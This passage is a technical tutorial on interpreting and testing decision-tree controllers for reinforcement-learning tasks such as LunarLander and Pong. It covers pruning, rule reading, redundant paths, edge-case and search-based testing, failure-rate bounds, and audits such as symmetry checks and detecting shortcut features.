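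The large spread for the 126-leaf tree may also be a sign of crashes. A lander that scores 250 in three episodes out of four and −100 in the fourth would average 162.5 with a spread of 152, almost exactly that tree's figures. The tree may therefore be crashing about a quarter of the time, so it helps to record the share of crashes next to the average.

The floor test also depends on luck, since a harmful cut can pass on a good run. *dtControl2+ε* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem. For each node whose two children are leaves, it tries replacing the node with a single leaf. A model checker, a program that works from the task's transition probabilities instead of sampled episodes, then calculates the exact value of each shortened controller. The method makes the cut that lowers the value least, and stops when every remaining cut would lower it by more than the user allows. Like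 SPOT, it needs a complete model of the task, so it is a poor fit for LunarLander.

### The reading procedure

Once the tree is short enough, it helps to rearrange it, because the printed order of the tests reflects how the tree was built and not how the controller behaves. A thorough reading has six steps:

1. Write each leaf as a box, with a lower and upper limit for every reading on its path, and add the action.
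2. Convert the limits to physical units.
3. Record how many steps each leaf handled in a set of test episodes.
4. Group the leaves by action, so that all the conditions for firing the main engine, for example, stand together.
5. Plot the action against two readings at a time, keeping the others fixed.
6. Replay an episode as a sequence of leaves.

The four-leaf example already uses metres and seconds, so its table needs no conversion. The last column covers the descent from rest at 30 m.

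| Leaf | Height (m) | Downward speed (m/s) | Action | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 12 | up to 6 | coast | 39 |
| 2 | above 12 | above 6 | fire | 6 |
| 3 | up to 12 | up to 1 | coast | 37 |
| 4 | up to 12 | above 1 | fire | 42 |

Grouping the tree's rules by action reduces them to two speed limits. The craft fires when its speed exceeds 6 m/s at heights above 12 m, or 1 m/s at lower heights.

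One plot can show the whole policy when the tree uses only two readings. Custode and Iacca could draw a complete map of their MountainCar tree because the car has only a position and a speed. LunarLander has eight readings, so a two-dimensional plot has to hold six of them fixed, and the picture may change completely when one of those six changes, for instance when a leg touches the ground. It's best to take the fixed values from a recorded episode, so that the plot shows states that can occur.

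The replay shows the order of events, which the step counts leave out. The craft spends 3.1 s in leaf 1, alternates between leaves 1 and 2 for 1.4 s, stays in leaf 4 for 1.7 s, and then alternates between leaves 3 and 4 for the last 6.2 s, which is half the descent.

A short calculation explains why. The craft enters the lower branch at 12 m and 6 m/s, and the engine's net braking is 3 m/s each second. The distance it needs to slow to 1 m/s is

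(6² − 1²) / (2 × 3) = 5.83 m.

That leaves 6.17 m, which it descends at about 1 m/s. The tree contains only the numbers 12, 6 and 1, so it doesn't show the braking distance, which depends on the dynamics, meaning how the craft responds to its engine. With a weaker engine whose net braking was only 1 m/s each second, a craft following the same tree would hit the ground at about 3.5 m/s and crash. A person who reads a tree without knowing the dynamics learns what the controller will do in a given state, but not what will happen to the craft as a result.

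### A published LunarLander tree

Silva and colleagues also trained rule lists, which are trees where a successful test always leads straight to an action. The best LunarLander list had 16 rules, and the published version leaves out redundant ones. Custode and Iacca reprint it with all its thresholds. The controller takes the action attached to the first test that succeeds. A positive angle means the craft leans to the left, and a positive angular velocity means it is turning anticlockwise.

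| Rule | Test | In physical units | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | angular velocity > 0.04 | turning anticlockwise faster than 0.1 rad/s | right engine |
| 2 | vertical speed > −0.35 | falling slower than 2.6 units/s, or rising | nothing |
| 3 | angular velocity > −0.22 | turning clockwise slower than 0.55 rad/s | nothing |
| 4 | angle > −0.04 | leaning right by less than 2.3° | left engine |
| 5 | left leg contact > 0.5 | left leg on the ground | main engine |
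| 6 | horizontal speed > 0.32 | moving right faster than 1.6 units/s | main engine |
| 7 | vertical position > −0.11 | less than 0.7 units below the pad, or above it | left engine |
| 8 | angle > 0.15 | leaning left by more than 8.6° | left engine |
| 9 | horizontal position > −0.34 | less than 3.4 units left of the pad, or right of it | left engine |
| 10 | none | all other states | main engine |

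Grouping the rules by action exposes the fault. The main engine, the only one that can slow the descent, appears in rules 5, 6 and 10. To reach any of these rules, a craft must be falling faster than 2.6 units/s, turning clockwise at 0.55 rad/s or more, and leaning to the right. If a craft falls straight down without turning, rule 3 applies and the craft does nothing, however fast it is falling. The list therefore can't brake an ordinary descent, which fits the average of −78.4 that Silva and colleagues report for it. The soft version averaged 84.5 before hardening.

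Rule 8 can never apply, because a craft that fails rule 4 already leans to the right. Rule 7 applies to nearly every case that reaches it, so rules 9 and 10 concern only craft well below the level of the pad, over low ground beside it. The rules also treat the two directions of rotation differently. The right engine responds to a slow anticlockwise turn at any speed of descent, but the left engine responds only to a clockwise turn more than five times as fast, and only if the craft is falling quickly.

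The action names also need checking. The rules in this list fire the right engine during an anticlockwise turn, but Custode and Iacca's own best tree fires the left engine during a strong anticlockwise turn. These are unlikely both to be right for the same craft, so the labels in one of the figures are probably swapped. Firing each engine for a single step in the simulator and watching the angular velocity would show which labels are correct.

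This best tree takes much more work to read because it is oblique. Custode and Iacca ignored the leg contacts, grouped position with speed to get a rough forecast of the next position, and dropped terms that were small on average. The resulting short rule for the third test fires the main engine when the angular velocity is below a multiple of the horizontal speed. The rule omits vertical speed, although its weight in the tree (0.653) is not much smaller than that of horizontal speed (0.791).

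Dropping it is reasonable for typical states but not for a fast fall. For an upright craft directly above the pad, at a vertical position of 0.5 with a vertical speed of −0.5 and no sideways motion or rotation, the full test fires the main engine but the short rule doesn't. The simplification does no harm here because the fourth test would have fired the engine anyway, but a reader would have to check the full weights to know that. Custode and Iacca advise keeping the details in safety-critical uses.

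### When a correct path misleads

A path shows exactly which tests led to an action, but some of those tests may be unnecessary. In the four-leaf example, the path for a craft at 20 m falling at 7 m/s tests whether it is above 12 m and whether it is falling faster than 6 m/s. The craft fires, but its height is irrelevant because it would also fire at that speed below 12 m. A craft falling at 0.5 m/s coasts at any height. Height matters only between 1 and 6 m/s. The root test can't be deleted because the tree needs it for those speeds, so it appears on every path and looks important even when height doesn't affect the action.

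Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, show that this redundancy is normal. They proved that a path can be arbitrarily longer than the explanation it contains, even in the smallest possible tree. They found redundant paths in trees from many learning algorithms, in textbook examples, and in trees optimised to be small. Only a very restricted class of functions allows a tree with no redundancy.

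Removing the surplus tests from an explanation is easy. For an axis-aligned tree, an engineer can drop one test from the path, which enlarges the leaf's box, and check whether the larger box overlaps any leaf with a different action. If it doesn't, the test was unnecessary and can stay out. Repeating this for each test leaves a set from which no other test can be removed. The result may depend on the order in which the tests are tried, so an action can have more than one minimal explanation. Izza and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms for this and report negligible running times.

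*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) includes a LunarLander path with a more obvious redundancy. The path fires the main engine if vertical speed is at most −0.05, angular velocity is at most 0.02, and vertical speed is at most −0.1. Any state that passes the third test also passes the first, so the first is redundant. Writing the leaf as a box removes this kind of repetition automatically, but not the kind in the four-leaf example, where the surplus test is on a different reading.

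Correlated readings cause a different problem, because a tree may test one reading when the right action depends on another. Suppose someone distils a tree from descents that all start at rest. While the small lander coasts, its speed and height determine each other, and it passes 6 m/s at a height of 21 m. A test for "height below 21 m" then separates the first coasting phase from the first firing just as well as "speed above 6 m/s", and the fitting algorithm may pick either. The two rules give different results if a descent starts at 4 m/s. That craft reaches 6 m/s at 25 m, but the height rule would let it coast down to 21 m, where it is falling at 7.2 m/s. A height test may therefore be standing in for a speed test, and a reader can check by trying states in which the two readings don't follow their usual relationship.

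If the tree is a distilled copy, its rules describe the teacher only at leaves that copy the teacher well. Němeček, Pevný and Marecek, in *Improving the Usefulness of Decision Trees as Explanations*, point out that trees whose leaves differ widely in accuracy can give misleading explanations, and they train a shallow tree to make its worst leaf as accurate as possible. A tree that agrees with the teacher 95% of the time overall could still have a rarely used leaf that agrees only half the time. Listing each leaf's agreement next to its step count shows such leaves. When the tree itself flies the craft, its rules describe the controller exactly, even if they copy the teacher poorly.

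Results on LunarLander also support Bastani and colleagues' warning against simply counting disagreements with the teacher. Qian and colleagues copied a network trained with DQN, a form of Q-learning, into a tree and into a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the readings for each action. The tree agreed with the network in 78% of states but earned 45.6% of its return, while the regression agreed in 73% of states and earned 198.4% of the network's return.

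### Explanations written by a language model

Qian and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to describe paths through the tree in prose. Their prompt contains the task's name, the current readings and the tree's structure. In it, they ask the model to compare each reading with its threshold and state whether the test is true or false, name the leaf and its sample counts, and then explain the action in two or three sentences with a reason that fits the task.

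The paper's printed example comes from Ms. Pac-Man. The model correctly followed three tests to action 7, in a leaf where the network had chosen that action for 75,899 of 76,141 samples (99.7%). In its explanation, the model only restated that one reading was above its threshold and two were below, and called the state a high-certainty case. The readings in this game are 16 unnamed outputs of an image-processing network, so the model had little other information to use. The remark about certainty is also easy to misread, because the 99.7% measures how consistently the network chose the action, which could still be wrong.

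LunarLander's readings have physical meanings, which makes good explanations easier to write and wrong ones more convincing. In the path with the redundant test, the example craft was falling at 4.4 units/s. A model might well write that the main engine fired because the craft was falling fast. That describes the state accurately but misrepresents the rule, because the leaf covers every descent faster than 0.75 units/s and the engine would have fired at a fraction of the craft's speed. One way to catch this mistake is to test what the explanation predicts. If the engine fired because the craft was falling fast, halving the speed should change the action, but the tree gives the same action for the slower state.

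The model may also explain the wrong tree. Qian and colleagues cut their printed trees to a depth of three to make them legible, but they used the full trees to measure returns and agreement. A leaf in the short version shows the most common action among the branches beneath it, so the full tree may choose a different action for a particular state. The prompt template lets the user refer the model to the printed figure, and the explanation would then describe a tree that no one tested.

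Following a path requires no judgement, so ordinary code can do it without error on the full tree. The code can also remove redundant tests and convert the units before passing the path to a language model. The model then only has to put the result into words, and a second script can check that every number in its text matches the path. If the model adds a purpose, such as "to avoid drifting off the pad", no script can check it, because a tree stores actions and thresholds but no goals. Testing such a claim requires changing the relevant readings and running the controller again.

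## Choosing edge cases and running them

Reading a tree can lead an engineer to suspect faults, and tests can confirm or rule out many of them. An edge case is a rare or extreme state that an engineer chooses to test. Edge cases are easier to choose for a tree than for a neural network because the tree's thresholds mark where the action can change. With a neural network, the engineer mostly has to guess which states are interesting.

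### Two kinds of test

A single-state test gives the tree one state and checks which action it picks. A closed-loop test starts the simulator in that state, lets the tree fly the craft, and checks how the run ends. In the notation of Demirović and colleagues, π(S) is the action for state S, and a run is a trace S₀, S₁, S₂, … in which

S_i = E(S_{i−1}, π(S_{i−1})),

where E is the environment. A single-state test examines only π(S₀). It needs no simulator, so an engineer can run thousands in a second. A closed-loop test examines the whole trace.

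A tree can choose the right action in an edge case and still fail the run. Suppose the four-leaf lander is at 10 m and falling at 8.5 m/s. The tree fires the engine, which is plainly the right action, and keeps firing all the way down. Net braking of 3 m/s each second over 10 m reduces the square of the speed by 2 × 3 × 10 = 60, so the craft touches down at √(72.25 − 60) = 3.5 m/s. The run fails because the limit is 2 m/s.

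The reverse happens at 0.3 m and 1 m/s, where the tree coasts. A reviewer who expects the engine to be on so close to the ground would mark that as a fault. But a tenth of a second later, when the craft is falling at 1.2 m/s, the engine fires, and the craft lands safely at about 1.1 m/s.

Single-state tests are best for rules that must hold whatever happens next, such as never firing the main engine with both legs on the ground. They also catch differences between the printed tree and the code that runs on the craft. Checking whether the craft lands requires a closed-loop test.

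### Choosing states from the tree

The obvious first cases are just on either side of each threshold. The other readings matter too, because a threshold may affect the action only for some of their values. In the four-leaf example, height matters only between 1 and 6 m/s, so comparing 11.99 m with 12.01 m is useful at 5 m/s but not at 0.5 m/s. The exact threshold value also needs a test. The descent from rest reaches 12.00 m at 6.0 m/s, where "h > 12" is false and the engine fires. If a programmer had typed "h >= 12" instead, the craft would coast.

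At a corner of a leaf's region, several readings are at their limits at once. The small lander coasts in its first leaf, where the lowest and fastest corner is at 12 m and 6 m/s. If braking starts too late, the problem will show up there first. LunarLander has too many corners to test without choosing among them. A leaf with two limits on each of the six continuous readings has 2⁶ = 64 corners, and a tree with 32 such leaves has 2,048. It makes sense to pick the physically worst ones, such as those where the lander is low, fast and tilted.

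Rarely visited leaves deserve tests because ordinary episodes hardly exercise them. *TripleTree* (Bewley and Lawry, 2021) fits a tree to an agent's log and stores in each leaf the action, the number of samples, the average return from there on, and the probability of moving to each other leaf. The same statistics can be recorded for a tree policy. In the descent from rest, the small lander enters the first leaf seven times. It moves from there to the firing leaf above 12 m six times and to the firing leaf below 12 m once. That single transition starts the final braking, and a tester who looked only at step counts could easily miss it.

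The ends of the start range are worth running, but the worst start may lie between them. The small lander slows to about 1 m/s by a height of 6.2 m whether it starts at 0 or 4 m/s. When it starts at 0.2 m/s, it is at 12.01 m where the lander that started from rest was at 12.00 m, so it coasts for one more step and slows to about 1 m/s only at 5.2 m, a metre lower.

A trained policy can fail an easier case after passing a harder one. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, took CartPole starting states that a policy could handle and made them easier by reducing the pole's initial angle. The policy then failed in more than 100 cases.

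Sensor faults need a different test set-up because the tree's readings no longer match the craft's true state. Suppose the small lander's altimeter reads too high, so the final braking starts late. A craft that starts from rest still lands safely with an error of 5 m, but hits the ground at 2.5 m/s with an error of 7 m. Testing several error sizes gives the engineer a tolerance to compare with the altimeter's data sheet, which is more useful than a single pass or fail.

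### When an unreachable failure matters

The failing state at 10 m and 8.5 m/s can't occur in normal use. Above 12 m the craft coasts only at speeds up to 6 m/s, and one step of coasting adds 0.2 m/s, so it never exceeds 6.2 m/s from any permitted start.

Changing the leaf's action wouldn't help either, because the fastest survivable speed at 10 m is √(4 + 60) = 8 m/s even with the engine on throughout. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) counts a test as valid only if some sequence of actions would pass it. By that standard this test is invalid, and failing it isn't evidence of a fault in the tree.

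It still matters if something could bring the craft there, or close to it:

- **A sensor fault.** If the speed sensor reads 2.5 m/s too low, the craft coasts to 8.6 m/s before braking. The engine then cuts out whenever the true speed falls to 3.5 m/s, and the craft lands at about that speed. To reproduce this, the test has to corrupt the reading throughout the run. Starting at 8.5 m/s with a healthy sensor is a different test.
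- **A new start condition.** A craft released at 20 m and 11.5 m/s fires all the way down and passes exactly through 10 m at 8.5 m/s. The remedy is a stronger engine or a limit on the starts.
- **A later edit.** If someone raises the upper speed threshold from 6 to 8.5, a craft starting from rest begins its final braking at 8.6 m/s and hits the ground at 2.2 m/s.

The case is worth keeping on file, marked as unreachable from the current starting states, and rechecking whenever those states, the sensors or the thresholds change.

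### Ten tests for LunarLander

The simulator has documented settings for gravity, wind and turbulence, but none for the start state. Gross and colleagues built their tool partly to fill this gap. It wraps the simulator's reset and step commands so a tester can set the state after a reset, alter readings before the policy receives them, and log every step.

In *lunar_lander.py*, the source code of an older release, the legs are separate bodies on hinges. If a test harness moves only the hull, the legs stay behind and the joints will jerk the craft. It is often easier to fly to the desired state with a scripted series of actions and then hand over to the tree. Moving the craft by hand also produces a false jump in the score, because the shaping part of the reward is the change since the previous step. A test that starts halfway down should be judged by its landing and not by the 200-point mark.

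A test of a false leg contact should change only the readings passed to the tree. The simulator switches the wind off while a leg touches the ground, so changing the simulator's own contact flag would also stop the wind. The documentation calls the first contact reading the left leg, but the code creates the first leg to the right of the hull, so testing both legs avoids relying on the label.

In the table, "lands" means that the craft comes to rest between the flags within 1,000 steps without its hull touching the ground. The flags stand 2 units either side of the centre. This is stricter than the simulator, which gives the landing bonus for coming to rest anywhere in view. It is also stricter than the rule used by Gross and colleagues, who count only crashes and leaving the view as failures, so a craft that hovers until time runs out would pass. In a normal start, the craft begins at the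 top centre. Cases 1, 6, 7, 9 and 10 have no random push.

| Case | Start or setting | Reason | Expected behaviour | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal start | baseline for the other cases | falls, brakes and settles | lands |
| 2 | normal start, push of 1,000 to the right and 1,000 down | corner of the start range; about 4 units/s each way | cancels the drift and brakes early | lands |
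| 3 | 6 units up, 2 right of centre, drifting right at 2 units/s, leaning right by 0.3 rad | the main engine would add to the drift | turns back before a long burn | lands |
| 4 | 4 units above the pad, upright, falling at 6 units/s | full braking needs about 2.4 units | fires the main engine at once | first action is the main engine; lands |
| 5 | one leg down, leaning 0.1 rad towards it | a contact reading has just switched | settles on the other leg | at rest within 200 steps, without lifting off |
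| 6 | normal start, one contact reading stuck at 1 | the tree may use its ground rules in the air | still brakes | lands |
| 7 | normal start, height reading 0.15 (1 unit) too high | braking may start late | lands a little harder | lands |
| 8 | normal start with random push, wind power 15, turbulence 1.5 | sideways force and twisting | corrects drift and tilt | lands wherever a reference controller does |
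| 9 | normal start, gravity −11.9 | net braking falls from about 7.5 to 5.6 units/s² | burns for longer | lands |
| 10 | normal start, gravity −3 | the engine easily overpowers gravity, so the craft may hover | burns briefly | lands |

The push speeds and braking figures follow from the engine power and body sizes in the older code. The published rule list that Silva and colleagues extracted would do nothing in case 4 and fail immediately.

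The simulator comes with a simple hand-written controller, which can serve as the reference in case 8 and as a check on the other physical starts. If this controller lands, the case is solvable, but if it crashes, a better controller might still land.

Each case needs several random seeds, because the terrain and the engine's thrust vary. In version 3, the Farama Foundation made each reset draw a new starting point for the wind. Older code draws it only once, when the simulator is created, so resetting with the same seed doesn't reproduce the wind.

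### How much a clean record proves

Passing all ten cases gives no failure rate, because the engineer chose them and they don't occur with their natural frequency. A rate requires random starts drawn from the conditions the craft will meet. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p = 3/n,

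which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and warns against concluding from zero events that there is no risk. For 99% confidence the bound is about 4.6/n.

Many published scores are based on 100 episodes. If a policy lands safely in all 100, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 landings without a failure, that limit falls to 0.3%. Lin and colleagues trained a LunarLander policy that failed in 164 of 100,000 random runs, or 0.164%. A policy with that failure rate would get through 100 runs without a failure about 85% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.164% would take about 1,830 runs without a failure.

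The bound applies only to the policy that flew those runs. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took test cases from the training logs of three neural-network controllers and reran them with the final versions. The result changed in 2% of cases for a parking task, 7.9% for a walking robot and 10% for a small self-driving car. Many of these changes were from pass to fail, including 291 of the car's 5,162 cases. Editing a tree also changes the policy, so an edited tree needs a new count.

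### Searching for failures

When failures are this rare, random testing spends nearly all its time on safe landings. Search-based testing uses the results of earlier runs, or knowledge of the task, to choose the next start. The studies below tested neural networks, but most of their methods only need to run the policy, so those should work on a tree unchanged.

In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) fixed LunarLander's terrain and varied only the initial push, up to 1,000 in each direction. They ran 4 million evenly spaced pushes, and about 0.5% failed. The failures were clustered, with a dense region among pushes to the right and down. Gross and colleagues found the same weak region with random testing, so it appears as case 2. The weakness may be specific to that policy or terrain, so the mirror-image push is worth testing too.

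Mazouni and colleagues then tried two versions of a fuzzer, a program that makes small random changes to earlier tests. Both prefer starting states where a small change alters the reward a lot, and keep a changed state if it lowers the reward. With 5,000 tests per method, both fuzzers found more failures than random testing on six of seven tasks. On the seventh, LunarLander, random testing and both fuzzers found about the same number despite the clusters. One version also favoured unfamiliar runs, the original method's main claimed advantage, but it never found more failures than the simpler version.

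Lin and colleagues' explanation is that some safe landings on LunarLander also earn low rewards, so a search that follows low rewards can end up among harmless starts. Their own method ignores rewards. The tester first states where the task looks hardest, which for LunarLander means the strongest pushes. The method then places each new test in the widest gap left by earlier tests, counting gaps at the edges of the range at full width and gaps between tests at half. If earlier tests lie at 0.3 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the next goes close to 0. The method therefore tests the edges first, then fills in the rest of the range evenly.

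They compared the average number of tests before the first failure, over 20 repetitions. Their LunarLander pushes went up to 1,500 in each direction.

| Task | Hardest region first | Random | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 63 | 492 | 2,341 |
| LunarLander | 70 | 533 | 616 |
| MountainCar | 444 | 2,177 | 96 |

In MountainCar, Lin and colleagues expected failures at the centre of the start range, but the failures lay to one side, and the reward-guided fuzzer found them much sooner. Its count of 96 excludes 2,000 preparatory runs, though, so its advantage is smaller than it looks. Across several training algorithms, Lin and colleagues found blocks of failures in the regions they had predicted, as well as isolated failures elsewhere, which an engineer who tests only the corners would miss.

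LunarLander runs take milliseconds, so a few thousand tests take little time. Where each run is slow or uses real hardware, a learned model can choose which tests to run. Xu and colleagues trained a model on the step-by-step training logs of their three controllers. The model predicts several complete episodes from each proposed start and estimates the chance of failure, and only the 50 most promising starts go to the real simulator. Starts already recorded as failures in the log don't count. The best version found an average of 14.5 new failures in the parking task, compared with 11.2 for the best competing method. The averages were 21.5 and 17.6 for the walking robot, a difference that could be chance, and 12.2 and 6.8 for the car.

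This approach suits a distilled tree less well. The model learns a controller's behavior from its training log, so training it on the teacher's log would teach it the teacher's behavior rather than the tree's. Recorded runs of the tree itself would be a better source, if there are enough of them.

Failures found by any of these methods are worth keeping as a fixed test set for later versions of the tree. A set built only from one tree's failures could become too easy once they are fixed. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes choosing test cases by running several different policies on each candidate, and favours cases that are solvable, difficult and different from one another. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that even a long search that finds no failures does not guarantee there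 are none. A verifier can sometimes find a rare failure that every search has missed.

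## Looking for anomalies in rules and logs

A controller can pass its tests while relying on the wrong information. In the Atari game Pong, trained controllers won by using the position of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. This worked because the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the fault did not show in their scores. Auditors look for such faults in the printed rules and in the logs of the controller's runs.

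### A checklist

The signs in this table only mark places to investigate, because each can also have a harmless explanation.

| What to look for | How it shows | Harmless if |
|---|---|---|
| A reading that should not matter | at least one test uses it | it reliably stands in for something that does matter |
| A missing reading that should matter | no test uses it | other readings carry the same information |
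| A threshold outside the physical range | every logged state takes the same branch, or the number makes no sense in its unit | the test is a leftover and can go |
| A leaf without visits | its count stays at zero | it covers a rare emergency |
| Opposed actions in neighbouring boxes | "left engine" and "right engine" meet at a threshold with no "do nothing" between them | the task has no neutral action |
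| Rapid switching | the log alternates between the same two leaves | the engine can keep up |
| Left-right asymmetry | a mirrored state does not get the mirrored action | either action works there |

If a tree is too large to read, a quick way to start looking for anomalies is to count how many tests use each reading. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) gives these counts for trees with about 1,800 tests and 50 readings. The distance to the nearest target accounts for 18% of the tests, nine times what it would if all readings were tested equally often.

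A reading that ranks low in importance can still matter. *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Stieger, 2025) ranked LunarLander's readings by their importance in distilled trees, and horizontal position came last. Yet networks trained with horizontal position and one leg contact removed landed far less often than networks trained with both leg contacts removed.

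If a controller's rules leave out a reading relevant to its goal, the reward may be at fault. In the games Seaquest and Kangaroo, Kohler and colleagues found that the most important readings had nothing to do with the stated goals of rescuing divers and reaching a captive joey. The controllers fought sharks and monkeys instead, because the games reward that.

A script can find neighbouring leaves with opposed actions by comparing every pair of leaves. Each leaf covers a box of states, and two boxes are neighbours if they meet at a threshold on one reading and overlap on all the others. A tree with 32 leaves has only 496 pairs. The check is useless in CartPole because the only actions are left and right, so any two neighbouring leaves with different actions are opposed.

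Rapid switching shows up in the log. In the last 6.2 s of its descent from rest, the four-leaf lander fires its engine 25 times, for a tenth of a second each. The simulated engine can do this, but a real one might not be able to restart four times a second. If a run cycles through the same few leaves until time runs out, the machine may have frozen.

### The symmetry check

LunarLander is nearly symmetric. The terrain varies from one episode to the next, but neither side is harder on average, so a good controller should treat left and right alike. With positions x and y, speeds vx and vy, angle θ, angular velocity ω and leg contacts cL and cR, the mirror image of a state is

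M(x, y, vx, vy, θ, ω, cL, cR) = (−x, y, −vx, vy, −θ, −ω, cR, cL).

The check has four steps:

1. Take states from the tree's own logs and look up the action for each.
2. Mirror each state and look up the action again.
3. In the second action, swap the left and right engines. "Main engine" and "do nothing" stay as they are.
4. Compare the two actions, and group the mismatches by leaf.

The published rule list by Silva and colleagues fails this check quickly. All three craft below are in the air above the pad.

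| State | Action | Action expected in the mirrored state | Action found there |
|---|---|---|---|
| falling at 1.5 units/s, turning anticlockwise at 0.25 rad/s | right engine | left engine | nothing |
| falling at 3.75 units/s, drifting right at 2 units/s, leaning right by 0.1 rad, turning clockwise at 0.75 rad/s | main engine | main engine | right engine |
| falling at 3.75 units/s, drifting right at 1 unit/s, not turning | nothing | nothing | nothing |

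The first mismatch is serious, because the mirrored craft leans another 14° every second and the controller does nothing about it. In the third case the actions match, but both are wrong, since the craft should be braking. A symmetry check can't find a fault that is the same on both sides. The engine labels in this list may be mixed up, but that doesn't affect the result, because the check swaps the two engines.

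Some mismatches are harmless. Suppose the right engine fires when the craft turns anticlockwise faster than 0.10 rad/s, and the left engine fires when it turns clockwise faster than 0.12 rad/s. The actions differ only between these two speeds, so the clockwise rotation the tree leaves uncorrected is at most slightly faster than the anticlockwise rotation it leaves uncorrected. An upright, centred and motionless craft is its own mirror image, so a tree that fires a side engine in that state always produces a mismatch. This mismatch is harmless if the tree corrects the resulting tilt. If the teacher's Q-values for the two actions are almost equal, either action is probably acceptable.

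Mismatches that last for many steps need a closed-loop test with mirrored starts. Suppose an engineer flies 100 pairs of runs, with a push to the right in one run of each pair and an opposite push to the left in the other. In 12 pairs only the run pushed right crashes, in two only the run pushed left crashes, and in the other 86 both runs have the same outcome. If direction made no difference, the 14 pairs with different outcomes would split at least this unevenly only about 1.3% of the time.

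A high-scoring controller can still handle mirror-image situations differently. Bewley and Lawry fitted a TripleTree to 100,000 logged steps of a neural network that flew LunarLander with throttle control and was the best controller in a public collection. TripleTree chooses splits that group states with similar actions, future returns and changes in state by the next step. The resulting 450-leaf tree showed higher returns for approaches from the left. From the right, the craft took a wider path and sometimes missed the landing zone, then lost points moving along the ground into place. It also returned directly to upright from a tilt to one side but overshot from the other. Bewley and Lawry called the policy "chronically asymmetric". They reconstructed these paths from averages in the leaves, so mirrored test flights would be stronger evidence.

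### The Pong fault

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found the Pong fault by reading a tree. They had trained networks on object positions and the distances between objects, then used VIPER to distill each network into a tree. In one Pong state, the path to the action tested the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball.

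They then found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay. To measure this, they let a random player play 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the paddle and the ball every tenth frame. The correlation was 99.6%, and Kohler and colleagues later reported 99.9%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable signal.

To confirm the fault, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Scores fell to the level of random play, both for their own controllers and for ordinary networks trained on pixels. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network, had not exposed the problem because they marked both paddles and the ball, which looked sensible. Delfosse and colleagues fixed the fault by removing the opponent from the readings and training again.

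Kohler and colleagues found the same fault in a much smaller program from INTERPRETER. Here `gap` is the height of the player's paddle minus that of the ball. Heights count downward from the top of the screen, and all values are rescaled:

```
if gap <= -0.59:
    if ball_x <= -0.61:       up
    elif gap <= -0.81:        down
    else:                     stay
elif ball_x <= 0.05:
    if opponent_y <= 0.25:    down
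    else:                     up
elif ball_x - ball_y > -0.20 and gap > -0.43:
                              up
else:                         stay
```

Only one of the six conditions uses the opponent's height. Ranking the readings would probably not have raised suspicion, because the distance between the player's paddle and the ball came first. But the faulty test shows another sign from the checklist: the action switches directly between "up" and "down" at its threshold, with no "stay" in between.

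The repair replaced `opponent_y` with `ball_y` and left the threshold at 0.25. This worked without retraining because the two heights are almost interchangeable in normal play. If the readings had been on different scales, the threshold would have needed to change too.

To test the repair, Kohler and colleagues used a variant from *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of modified Atari games, in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the player hits it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) explains that the software keeps resetting the opponent's height to its previous value while the ball moves towards the player. The opponent's paddle then no longer shows where the ball is.

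| Study | Controller | Normal game | Modified game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delfosse and colleagues | network trained on pixels | 16.4 | random level with a hidden opponent |
| Delfosse and colleagues | tree that can use the opponent | 17.2 | random level with a hidden opponent |
| Delfosse and colleagues | tree retrained without the opponent | 17.5 | still plays with a hidden opponent |
| Kohler and colleagues | original program | 15.5 | drops with a motionless opponent |
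| Kohler and colleagues | edited program | equivalent to the original | no drop with a motionless opponent |

For comparison, random play scores −20.7 and a human player scores 14.6. Removing the opponent's position did not lower scores in the normal game, so the controllers had never needed it.

The edited program never refers to the opponent, so a reader can confirm from the rules alone that it no longer depends on the opponent. The games were still needed to show that it plays well.

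The 2025 paper argues that reinforcement-learning agents consistently learn shortcuts of this kind. It tests agents by changing games in ways that don't make them harder for people. The same test is useful for other controllers. If a change wouldn't trouble a person but the controller's score collapses, the controller probably depended on whatever changed.

### Carbon dioxide in a heating controller

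A rule that looks suspicious can also turn out to be sensible. Stieger examined a trained controller for the heating and ventilation of a four-zone office building with 37 sensor readings. A tree distilled from the controller's recorded decisions picks the control strategy, and its first test is whether carbon dioxide in zone 4 is at or below 446 parts per million. People breathe out carbon dioxide, so this reading probably shows whether anyone is there, and empty rooms need less heating. That would explain why the tree tests carbon dioxide before temperature, which seems odd for a heating controller.

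The carbon dioxide level could fail as a proxy for occupancy, as the proxy in Pong did. If people open the windows, the level falls even though the room is still occupied. Changing occupancy and ventilation separately in a simulator would show how the controller responds to each.

A second tree, which sets temperature and humidity, contains two stranger thresholds. One test checks whether outdoor carbon dioxide is at or below 561 parts per million, although outdoor air normally has about 430. The sensor may be near an exhaust vent, or the data may be wrong. Another test compares the heating demand in zone 4 with 16,208. Stieger lists this reading in watts per square metre, which would be impossible for a radiator. If the true unit is kilojoules per hour for the whole zone, the threshold is a reasonable 4.5 kilowatts. An engineer who trusted the listed unit could make a very bad edit.

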